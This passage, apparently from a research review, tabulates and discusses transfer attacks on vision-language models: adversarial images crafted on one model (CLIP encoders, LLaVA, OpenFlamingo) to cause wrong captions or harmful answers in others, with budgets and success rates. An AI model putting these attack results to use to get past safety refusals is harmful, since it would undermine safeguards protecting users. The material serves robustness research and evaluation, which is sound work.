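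The next table collects the transfer results. An asterisk marks results that can't be compared with other studies because there is no clean-image rate for the same test.

| Study | Source | Target | ε | Goal | Judge or measure | Clean image | Transferred image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo-9B | 4/255 | wrong caption | CIDEr | 79.7 | 8.3 |
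| Schlarmann and colleagues | OpenFlamingo-9B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4/255 | wrong caption | CIDEr | 115.5 | 25.5 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | one model | close relatives with extra training data | apparently none | harmful answer | Claude 3 Opus | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | one or eight models | unrelated models | apparently none | harmful answer | Claude 3 Opus | varies by model | little or no change |
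| Li and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16/255 | wrong caption | GPT-4o | 80.5 | 26.9 |
| Kwak and colleagues* | three CLIP models | Llama 4 Maverick | 16/255 | chosen caption | gpt-oss-20b | not reported | 46% |
| Kwak and colleagues* | three CLIP models | Gemma 3 4B | 16/255 | chosen caption | gpt-oss-20b | not reported | 25% |
| Kwak and colleagues* | three CLIP models | Qwen3-VL-235B | 16/255 | chosen caption | gpt-oss-20b | not reported | 65% |
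| Ishmam and colleagues* | Mantis-CLIP | LLaVA-1.6 | 12/255 | wrong answer | share of wrong answers | not reported | 78.9% |

The three newer studies show that attacks causing a model to misidentify what is in a picture can work on models with different encoders. This goes well beyond what the LLaVA and OpenFlamingo test established. The studies don't overturn the 2024 result, because none of them measured refusals, and a model that mistakes sheep for a moped may still refuse every harmful request.

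Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, and they say that optimising the images differently might have changed their 2024 findings. The models they tested differed mainly in the encoder and the language model, so the result gives little evidence about cross-attention models such as Llama 3.2 Vision or early-fusion models such as Llama 4.

Some other work suggests that attacks can transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one attack that made other models' output more toxic, and another that its developers claimed transferred to other open models. But toxic text is an easier goal than a useful answer to a harmful request, and a claim of transfer means little without the rate of harmful answers when the model sees a clean image. In Hossain and Imteaj's test, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 34% of requests when shown an image computed on MiniGPT-4. When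 Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with a clean image, it gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts, or 30%. The two tests used different prompts and judges, but LLaVA could easily have reached 34% without any transfer.
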